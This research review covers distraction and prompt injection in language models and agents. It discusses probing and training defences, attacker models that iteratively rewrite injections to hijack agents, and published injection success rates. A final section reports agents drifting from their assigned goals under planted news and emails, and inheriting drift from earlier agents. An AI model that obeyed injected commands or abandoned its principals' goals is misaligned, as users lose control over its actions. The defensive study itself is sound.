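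The same study contains a failure that attention can't explain. With identical shapes, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state at the answer position identified the right candidate 64 per cent of the time, while the model chose it 41 per cent of the time. The model had compared the shapes successfully and the result was present at the answer position, but the model didn't use it in its output. Strengthening or deleting the signal that the probe relied on changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

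### Recognizing a command and acting on it

Something similar may happen with injected commands. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a command in the prompt was an instruction to carry out or text to summarize. The probes still worked when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so the probes weren't relying on punctuation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this information was present in earlier layers than those where changing it affected what the model did. Edits in layers 8 to 16 along the direction that separates instructions from data never changed the model's choice of tool, but the same kind of edits in layers 18 to 22 changed it 82 to 98 per cent of the time.

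This fits the idea that a model can represent a command as data and still follow it, but doesn't establish that idea. The prompts in the editing test differed in which tool the user wanted, not in whether the text had authority. On more realistic injections in AgentDojo, editing along the same direction left the success rate close to its original 34.6 per cent. Editing along a direction calculated from earlier hijacked and resisted attempts lowered the rate to 21.2 per cent. So the signal that indicates a command's role is probably not the one that determines whether the model follows it.

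### How far the explanation reaches

Attention weights partly explain distraction, to a degree that depends on the distractor. Changing the weights alters the outcome for injected commands and for marked points in images. With plain irrelevant text, masking a few heads helps, but compensating for the lost attention weight does little, and most of the damage seems to be a change in what the other tokens represent. It would help to repeat the misspelt-word experiment with ordinary distractors, restoring the attention scores and the token contents separately.

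Nearly all the models that researchers have studied internally in this way are small, mostly with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The main exceptions are the 27-billion-parameter model in the masking experiment and the 70-billion-parameter model with the gates. The companies behind the strongest models don't release the weights, so outsiders can test only how those models behave. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, typing errors in a tenth of the words lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by about 9 points, and by about 15 points when it reasoned before answering. A much stronger model therefore has the same weakness, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the cause is the same.

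## Can resistance to distraction be trained?

Developers can train a model to resist distractors without knowing which part of the network goes wrong. They only need examples that contain distractors and a way to score the responses. But the model may learn to ignore only the distractors it trained on. People have a mild version of this problem, because learning to suppress one colour does not at first stop a new one from capturing their attention. A training method therefore has to improve resistance to distractors unlike those in training, without making the model much less useful. For example, training a booking agent never to open web pages would protect it from hidden commands on those pages, but would also stop it from booking trains.

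In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, whereas in reinforcement learning it earns rewards for its own. Many recent studies use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

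Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

### Training on cluttered questions

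Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct to go with their NoisyBench benchmark. Each item has a question and its answer, and may also include a hint with useful information, a distractor, or both. The model has to produce the answer from whatever accompanies the question. The distractors are random documents, random chats and hard negatives, as in the benchmark. The questions cover mathematics, coding, science, conversation and safety, and the largest version has 4.5 million items.

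When training rewards only the right answer, a booking agent that picks the right train by luck gets the same reward as one that found the Friday row and read it. Lee and colleagues therefore added a Rationale-Aware Reward. The model must copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and it gets an extra reward if a second model judges that this passage matches a reference. Like the masks that helped simulated robots learn in front of a moving background, this method relies on something outside the model to mark what matters during training.

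The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B, again as harmonic means over the benchmark's eleven datasets.

| Training | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement, answer only | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement, answer and rationale | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper gives an average of 55.5 in the bottom row and reports a gain of 55 per cent. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores is actually about 44.6, which makes the gain 25 per cent.

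Supervised training made the model much worse. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns to imitate new examples. Changing the prompt left the score with hard negatives almost unchanged, at 25.0. Reinforcement learning helped, but most of its benefit with hard negatives came from the ordinary reward, and the rationale reward added only 1.9 points. The gains were smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose score with hard negatives rose from 41.6 to 44.4 with both rewards.

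These results provide little evidence about how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of distractors. The training questions and documents came from different sources than the benchmark's, and Lee and colleagues checked for overlap. But training and the benchmark used the same three kinds of distractors, and the same procedure generated the synthetic hard negatives for both.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is resistance to distraction. With hard negatives present, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics from 14.4 to 27.2, but the model may simply have got better at mathematics. Lee and colleagues report that their method also improves performance without distractors, but scores with and without distractors can both rise while the gap between them stays the same. Better evidence is that the share of the model's reasoning misled by distractors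 fell during training with the rationale reward.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The untrained Qwen3-4B in this comparison averaged 24.6 with hard negatives, and the trained model averaged 33.4. The Qwen3-4B in the main benchmark averaged 32.7 without this training, almost as high as the trained model.

### A model that writes its own distractors

Another drawback of a fixed training set is that a distractor stops being useful once the model ignores it every time, because all the model's attempts then succeed and their advantages are zero. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write new distractors for itself throughout training.

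One network plays two roles, an adversary and a reasoner. The reasoner first attempts a mathematics problem eight times. The adversary writes two misleading hints for the same problem, and the reasoner then makes eight more attempts with each hint. The reasoner earns a reward for every correct answer, with or without a hint. The adversary's reward is the drop in success:

reward for a hint = success rate without the hint − success rate with it

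If the reasoner solves the problem seven times out of eight alone and three times out of eight with the hint, the hint's reward is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.5. If the reasoner solves it alone only one time out of eight, no hint's reward can exceed 0.125. The adversary therefore gains most from problems that the reasoner can solve but can also get wrong when misled.

Training Qwen3-4B with misleading hints improved its performance even on problems without hints. Its average across seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 47.8 to 58.0 per cent, while two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods with the same training budget reached 52.1 and 53.7 per cent. Fixed hints, even those written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than evolving ones.

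Training helped unevenly against other kinds of distractors. Zhang and colleagues found that the drop in performance caused by these distractors shrank from 9.4 to 4.9 on general-knowledge questions and from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science questions. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant information, the drop did not shrink (3.0 before training and 3.1 after), although this test was the closest in subject to the training problems. The model already coped well with these problems, so there may have been little room to improve. The difference in distractors may also explain the result. The adversary's hints are mostly half-true continuations of a solution, which mislead a model about how to solve the problem. An irrelevant number contains no such argument, so learning to doubt bad arguments may not help a model ignore it.

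The comparison also included three models trained with *helpful* hints, which degraded slightly more on average than the untrained model (10.5 to 11.2, compared with 10.5). Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model more likely to rely on whatever comes with a question. The differences are too small to establish this, though one of the three models degraded much more on the arithmetic problems (7.4).

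### Phone agents that learn to stop

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained agents that operate a phone from screenshots. They altered some steps in recorded tasks, by covering part of the screen or changing its contents or the goal, so that the original action no longer made sense. In these "traps", the agent should clear the obstruction, go back or end the task.

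The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, was first trained to imitate correct responses to traps and ordinary steps, then trained with reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for both choosing the right action and following its own stated reasoning, so it would receive less reward if it wrote that it should stop and then tapped the button anyway.

The traps made the zero-advantage problem severe because there is usually only one right way to stop, so all the attempts in a group tend to succeed or fail together. Hu and colleagues added two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to each group before calculating the average. If all eight attempts succeed, the average becomes 0.9 and each attempt is 0.1 above it, so the model still learns to favour that response. They also adjusted how strongly training responds to groups with little or a lot of variation.

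After training, the phone agent's success rate rose from 13.9 to 80.2 per cent on trap steps and from 60.4 to 65.6 per cent on ordinary steps. Imitation alone raised the trap figure to 71.2 per cent, whereas supervised training did great harm in NoisyInstruct. The phone agent mainly had to learn when to use a few simple actions, which may be easier to copy from examples. Training without traps raised the trap figure to only 16.8 per cent, so better general phone skills did not bring this kind of resistance.

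The drawbacks appeared when Hu and colleagues trained the agent on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another. The table shows the percentage of successful steps before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Traps, before | Traps, after | Ordinary steps, before | Ordinary steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITZ | AC | 16.8 | 51.7 | 61.5 | 50.7 |
| AC | AITZ | 7.5 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 35.1 |

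Much of the resistance carried over to the other collection, but the agents got worse at ordinary steps there, by 11 and 18 percentage points. They may have become too ready to stop, or they may have adapted too closely to the first collection. Testing an agent trained without traps in the same way would distinguish between these explanations. The resistance transferred to new recordings, but both collections used the same general kind of trap, so the test did not measure transfer to new kinds.

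### Training the instruction hierarchy

Training a model to resist distractors that claim authority requires a different kind of example, in which two messages give conflicting instructions and the model has to follow the one with higher authority. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed IH-Challenge, a collection of such conflicts, according to three rules.

First, the tasks should be easy apart from the conflict. If a model fails to count thousands of words, nobody can tell whether it misunderstood whose instructions take priority or just couldn't count. Second, a short program must be able to grade every response. For example, one task forbids the model from revealing a PIN, and a program can check whether the PIN appears. Language models are less reliable judges, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

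The third rule is to block shortcuts. A model could protect every PIN by refusing any request that mentions one. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranking message says is not confidential, and the model fails the task if it refuses.

An attacker model with no safety training creates the conflicts during the defender's training. It receives the higher-ranking instruction and writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the defender break that instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the defender, learns whether it worked, then revises and retries until it stops or runs out of attempts. The defender then trains on the final message. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find harder messages. The higher-ranking instruction never changes, so the marking program stays valid whatever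 the attacker writes.

Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually with a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. GPT-5-Mini's robustness to these attacks rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, although people made more attempts per task against the trained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). This is good evidence of transfer to new attacks, because people could revise their messages freely, but the tasks were of the same types as in training.

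In tests on different tasks, the model's score rose from 84 to 95 per cent on conflicts between system and user messages in longer conversations, and from 83 to 95 per cent on conflicts between developers and users. It stayed at 86 per cent on conflicts between system and developer messages, so the training had evidently not taught the whole hierarchy equally well. Results on prompt injection were also mixed. The score rose from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

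The model did no worse than before on the science and mathematics benchmarks. But its responses won 66 per cent of comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Robustness alone is a misleading measure, because a version trained without the tasks that punish needless refusal was slightly more robust (95.7 per cent) but scored 61 instead of 77 for helpfulness on safety-related requests.

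Guo and colleagues then reversed the roles, keeping the trained defender fixed and training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. So the defender was harder to attack, but someone willing to train an attacker could still find weaknesses.

### More attacks, or more kinds of attack?

Developers often collect training examples by running an automated attacker against a model and keeping every attack that works. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bigger collection produces a better defence, using two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

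PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B on 69 per cent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. He and colleagues trained defenders on each collection and tested them with three attacks not used in training. They repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B and with both supervised and reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE, their own attacker.

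| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But two of those differences amount to only one or two tasks, and even the third, 19 against 11, could partly be luck with so few tasks. The tasks were also unusually vulnerable. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results therefore show only that more examples don't necessarily make a defence better, not that they make it worse.

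He and colleagues think the attackers kept repeating themselves. An attacker that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can reuse it elsewhere to earn more reward. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but these depended on surface features of the text. RL-Hammer could satisfy its incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

PIPETTE rewards new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to a smaller set of recurring strategies. Another model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well the known strategies explain a new attack:

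bonus = 1 − score if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails

A successful attack earns a bonus of 0.1 if the known strategies explain it almost completely (a score of 0.9), and 0.8 if it works in an unfamiliar way (a score of 0.2).

Defenders trained on PIPETTE's collection did best in all four setups. That fits the idea that variety matters, but the collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues could have separated the effects of variety and size by training defenders on equally large samples from each collection.

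The standard training methods made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection reduced the share of clean tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40 to 15 per cent. A low hijack rate is less impressive if the agent also completes far fewer clean tasks.

To avoid this, He and colleagues' defender learns to check, before each action, whether the latest material contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned step serves the user's request. During training, it also earns a bonus for each word of its response that would be more likely if it had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. The researchers can make this comparison because they know where the injection is. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41 per cent of clean tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent, slightly more than before training.

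Models trained with the complete method also resisted most injections on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two benchmarks whose tasks they had not trained on. Prewritten injections succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times hijacked up to 10 per cent of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The highest rate was against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which already had an earlier form of instruction-hierarchy training. Before PIPETTE's training, the same search had hijacked 92.5 per cent of that model's tasks. But the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

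These attacks were new to the defender, though perhaps not very different from what it had trained on. It had practised on some of AgentDojo's weaker attacks early in training, but the researchers left those out of the tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that earlier trained defences learn patterns tied to the styles of injection they trained on. Benchmarks may not reveal this, because most contain a narrow range of attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways injections differ and finds that most of nine benchmarks cover only a small part of the possibilities.

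### Injection rates in a browser agent

Anthropic has published figures on resistance to prompt injections for a deployed product, its Claude for Chrome browser extension. The figures distinguish the model's own resistance from the protection provided by safeguards around it. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its models, rewarding them for recognizing injections in simulated web pages and refusing to follow them. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that scan untrusted material for injections and change the model's behaviour when they find one.

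The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

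The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with them was much safer than Opus 4.5 without them. A single rate for "Claude" would hide this difference, and anyone who builds an agent on a model without the safeguards can expect a rate closer to those in the first column.

The rates are per attack, and an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at 1.4 per cent each would have about a 13 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same page are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Anthropic says a 1 per cent rate still represents meaningful risk.

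All four models are now old, and their successors' rates may be quite different. Rates from other companies would be directly comparable only if they came from the same attacker, number of attempts and kind of task.

OpenAI's results were less favourable to safeguards. When Guo and colleagues added simple ones to their trained model, such as repeating the higher-ranking instruction, robustness improved only slightly or fell, and general performance suffered. A monitor that checked the model's output did help against determined people, reducing their success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent.

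### Does longer reasoning help?

Letting a model reason for longer would be a convenient remedy because it needs no extra training, but the evidence on whether it helps appears to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer and were less accurate with similar distractors, and they take this as a sign that more reasoning often makes performance worse. However, they measured the length of the reasoning but did not control it. A confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer, in which case cutting the reasoning short would not help.

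Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question and asked it repeatedly, with and without that text. Average accuracy usually changed little, but only because improvements on some questions cancelled out losses on others. They therefore measured instability, the average size of the change regardless of its direction:

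instability = average over all questions of |accuracy with the text − accuracy without it|

If accuracy rises by 20 points on one question and falls by 20 on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. The study also measured the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions, and corrected both measures for chance variation from repeated sampling.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced both the instability and the worst losses. More reasoning did not keep reducing them, and going from medium to high did not further reduce the worst losses for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. When GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, had to work step by step, its loss on the worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7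 to 6.4 points. On short factual questions, the loss fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

The types of error help explain this. On MMLU-Pro, the added text mostly caused calculation mistakes, which largely disappeared when GPT-5.4 reasoned at length. Most of the remaining errors came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule. A model can correct an arithmetic mistake by checking its work, but checking helps less when it cannot recall a fact.

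The two findings are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on the distractor. Made-up words give a model nothing to reason about, so it can use the extra reasoning on the question. A hard negative suggests a plausible but wrong line of reasoning, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to follow it. This could explain why the shopping agent fell for the air-fryer promotion only with a large reasoning budget. The explanation may not hold for every model, since a larger budget made no clear difference for OpenAI's o3. A direct test would use the same questions with both kinds of distractor and several fixed levels of reasoning.

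The content of the model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. PIPETTE's two checks direct the reasoning at the source of a request and the purpose of each action. A defender that learned only from the final outcome of each task, without the checks or the word-by-word feedback, reduced the success rate of one type of injection from 46.2 to 3.6 per cent, and the complete method reduced it to 1.4 per cent. The two differed more in useful work. Under attack, the complete method finished 58 per cent of the users' tasks, compared with 45 per cent for the simpler one.

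Ordinary training can also reduce resistance to distraction. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tracked the open model Olmo-3-7B through its development and found that instability rose when it learned to imitate good responses, and again when it learned from preferences between responses. Two other models showed a similar pattern. With irrelevant text added, Google's Gemma-4-12B lost 24.5 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions before such tuning and 40.7 points after it, although its accuracy without that text rose from 58.5 to 78.5 per cent. A developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed the larger losses on individual questions.

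## Is resistance to distraction a separate capability, and how can it be measured?

Resistance to distraction would count as a separate capability if models that resist one kind of distractor also tended to resist others, if general ability did not fully explain this tendency, and if training could improve it without changing general ability. Psychologists have applied similar standards to people and have had trouble meeting them, partly because resistance is hard to measure.

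### What an average change leaves out

Researchers usually measure distraction by how far accuracy falls when they add distractors. This can be misleading because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, adding meaningless text before each question changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by much more.

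Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in the mean change, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also report instability and worst-tail loss. Instability is the average size of the change on a question, regardless of direction, and worst-tail loss is the average fall in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Suppose the added text raises accuracy by 0.5 on two of ten questions, lowers it by 0.5 on another two and leaves the other six unchanged. The mean change is 0, but the instability is (4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.2. The worst-affected tenth is a single question, so the worst-tail loss is 0.5.

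Chance inflates both measures. The experimenters asked each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two batches of 20 attempts will differ by about 12.5 points on average by luck. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimate this noise by drawing simulated "with" and "without" batches from the same set of no-text answers, and subtract it. GPT-5.5's raw worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro was 20.6 points, of which 10.6 were noise, leaving 10.0. As a check, they also picked the worst questions using half the attempts and measured the loss on the other half, which gave 12.0 points.

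The table shows corrected results on MMLU-Pro for five models that answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

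The first four models are equally resistant when measured by average change, but GPT-5.5 is about twice as resistant as GPT-4.1 and Grok by worst-tail loss.

Within a model, the text tended to affect the same questions. When the researchers split each model's attempts on MMLU-Pro into halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. Between models, the correlation was 0.00. So the text did not make certain questions harder for all models, and a developer can't find one model's weak points by testing another.

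It is less clear that instability measures distraction. Meaningless text raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it would be odd to call that distraction. Models are also known to change their answers when a prompt is reworded or reformatted. To show that irrelevant text has an effect beyond that of any harmless change to the prompt, the experiment would need to compare it with changes like these.

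The published figures allow a rough check on whether the measure ranks models consistently. The study's eight models rank similarly by worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. Their order on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is quite different (about 0.29 with MMLU-Pro). For example, GPT-5.4 had the second-largest loss on MMLU-Pro and the smallest on SimpleQA. Eight models are very few, but susceptibility to distraction looks more like two weaknesses than one.

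### Why differences between scores are unreliable

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Measures of distraction usually subtract one score from another, which lowers reliability. If the two tests have the same spread of scores,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between the two tests. Suppose a test on clean pages and a test on cluttered pages each have a reliability of 0.9, and they correlate at 0.8. The difference then has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half of the variation in it is noise.

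The difference between the two scores is unreliable because both mostly reflect general ability, which the subtraction removes. Their errors are independent, so they add up instead of cancelling. The difference becomes less reliable as the correlation between the scores rises, and at a correlation of 0.88 its reliability would be only about 0.17.

Unreliable measures also correlate weakly with one another. Two difference scores with a reliability of 0.5 will correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measure the same capability. A weak correlation between two distraction tests is therefore poor evidence that they measure different things, unless both tests are known to be reliable.

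This noise is easier to reduce for models than for people. A person gets tired and learns from practice, but a model can start afresh on every question, so researchers can add questions and attempts until little noise remains. If each test had a reliability of 0.99 and the correlation between them were still 0.8, the difference between the two scores would have a reliability of 0.95.

However many questions a test includes, researchers still have to choose a scale for measuring resistance. Suppose distractors lower one model's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent and another's from 50 to 40. Both lose 10 points, but the stronger model keeps 89 per cent of its original accuracy and the weaker one 80 per cent, so the stronger model is more resistant in relative terms. It looks less resistant if we compare errors, because its errors have doubled while the weaker model's have risen by a fifth. Whether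 a study finds that resistance grows with ability can therefore depend on which measure it reports.

### What happened when psychologists tried this

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that psychologists use "reliable" in two senses. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, as the Stroop effect did in every attempt in a project that ran the same procedures in many laboratories. Researchers who compare individuals call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time. An effect replicates most easily when everyone shows it to about the same degree, but then people differ too little to rank consistently.

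They express this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Two tasks can measure each person equally precisely and still have different ICCs. If both have an error variance of 100 and no overall change between sessions, the ICC is 0.75 for a task where the variance between people is 300, but 0.2 for a task where that variance is 25.

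Hedge and colleagues gave groups of students seven popular tasks twice, three weeks apart. The tasks included the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow and ignore the symbols next to it. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* lists their study among several that found low reliability or weak correlations between tasks. A benchmark for models can have the same defect. If a pop-up lowers every agent's score by about ten points, the benchmark is good evidence that pop-ups distract agents, but it is useless for choosing between agents.

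Low reliability doesn't fully explain the weak correlations. In *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?* (2018), Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer used tasks with good reliability, and people's scores still correlated only weakly. The best statistical model separated the ability to hold back a habitual response from the ability to ignore distractors, but the model explained little of the variation. Older adults were worse than younger ones at holding back responses and better at ignoring distractors, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

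Christopher Draheim and colleagues replied in 2021 that the problem was mainly the tests, especially their use of differences in reaction time. They gave about 400 people tasks scored by accuracy instead, and these measures were more reliable and correlated more strongly with one another. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* also reports that redesigned tasks measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity* found that a single factor was enough to describe several kinds of inhibition in children aged 7 to 15.

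The reply is a good one, but Draheim's measures also correlated more strongly with working memory and reasoning. As the tests agreed more with one another, they became harder to distinguish from tests of general ability. This overlap may be real, since some psychologists think that control of attention is the main source of differences in general ability, in which case the two should correlate strongly. But a score that no longer subtracts a baseline will also reflect anything else that helps people do well on tests.

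### Counting missed alerts as well

Signal detection theory offers a way to combine an agent's responses to important notices and to distractors in one score:

d′ = z(share of valid alerts heeded) − z(share of distractors heeded)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.645. If an agent heeds alerts and distractors equally often, its d′ is 0.

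| Agent | Valid alerts heeded | Distractors heeded | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 95% | 10% | 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 |
| Cautious | 60% | 2% | 0.253 + 2.054 = 2.31 |

The cautious agent would score five times better on a benchmark that counted only distractors, but the attentive agent is better at telling distractors from valid alerts. If the attentive agent were equally cautious, heeding only 2 per cent of distractors, it would still heed about 81 per cent of valid alerts, assuming the normal curve is a fair description.

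Even so, the attentive agent may be the wrong choice at its current threshold. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 distractors and 10 valid alerts. On average, the attentive agent will follow about 100 distractors and miss 0.5 alerts, while the cautious one will follow 20 and miss 4. The attentive agent is preferable only if missing an alert is at least 23 times as harmful as following a distractor. d′ measures how well an agent distinguishes alerts from distractors, but the best threshold for following them depends on the job.

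Few of the machine studies allow this calculation. Most distraction benchmarks contain nothing off-task that the agent should attend to, and Shin's radiology cases contained no distractors to ignore. *CogBattery* is an exception because several of its tasks record both kinds of error. In one, the model has to say whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Like people, models said "match" more often to lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby position instead. But models also said "match" to 33 per cent of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 per cent for people. Many models were therefore hardly distinguishing matches from non-matches, which a comparison based only on lures would have missed.

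### Do tests of resistance agree with one another?

The clearest disagreement comes from two tests of the same family of models. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to process a text, for example by translating or tidying it. Each text contained three leftover remarks that looked like instructions, such as an editor's note or a request for a particular format. To pass, a model had to do the task, keep the right format and ignore all three remarks. The pass rate fell from 66.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6 per cent for the largest (235 billion).

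Lee and colleagues got the opposite result with irrelevant documents, chats and hard negatives. In six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less accuracy, though the two largest were almost the same. If resistance were a single capability, size should have affected both results in the same direction. The studies differ in other ways too, but the natural explanation is that ignoring useless information and ignoring a stray instruction are different skills. Larger models seem better at judging relevance but more likely to follow anything that looks like a request.

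The small models may have succeeded because they failed to recognize instructions inside a text at all. This would be enough to pass that part of the test, since none of the stray remarks was one that the model should have acted on. Without valid alerts, which a model should act on, the test can't distinguish good judgement from insensitivity.

*CogBattery* tested this more broadly, with 13 tasks grouped by their origin in psychology. Stroop, flanker and a task that requires holding back on certain trials were grouped under "cognitive control". If the groups corresponded to real capabilities, a model's score on one task should be easier to predict from other tasks in the same group. Taking the groups into account reduced the prediction error by only 3 per cent, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well. Nearly all the task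 scores were highly reliable, so noise does not explain this result. In simulations, the comparison with random groupings usually detected a grouping as strong as the one found in people.

This is evidence against a general capability for cognitive control in these 54 models. But *CogBattery* compared overall accuracy, partly because differences between conditions are so unreliable. A model's Stroop score therefore reflects both its ability to ignore the word and its ability to name the colour when the two match.

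### Goal drift

Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually abandons its original goal, test resistance over much longer tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as maximizing profit, and used news articles and emails to push them toward a different goal, such as cutting emissions. The main drift score is the drop, compared with an undisturbed run, in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its original goal. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

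Which models drifted most depended on the kind of pressure. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, the more capable models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced drift in all four. In another version, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps of the temporary goal, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

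Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, the agent drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they filled the agent's earlier turns with nonsense, drift increased with the number of those turns. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of behaviour already in their context, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. In the psychologists' terms, this is closer to selection history than to salience capture.

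*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which hardly drifted under pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

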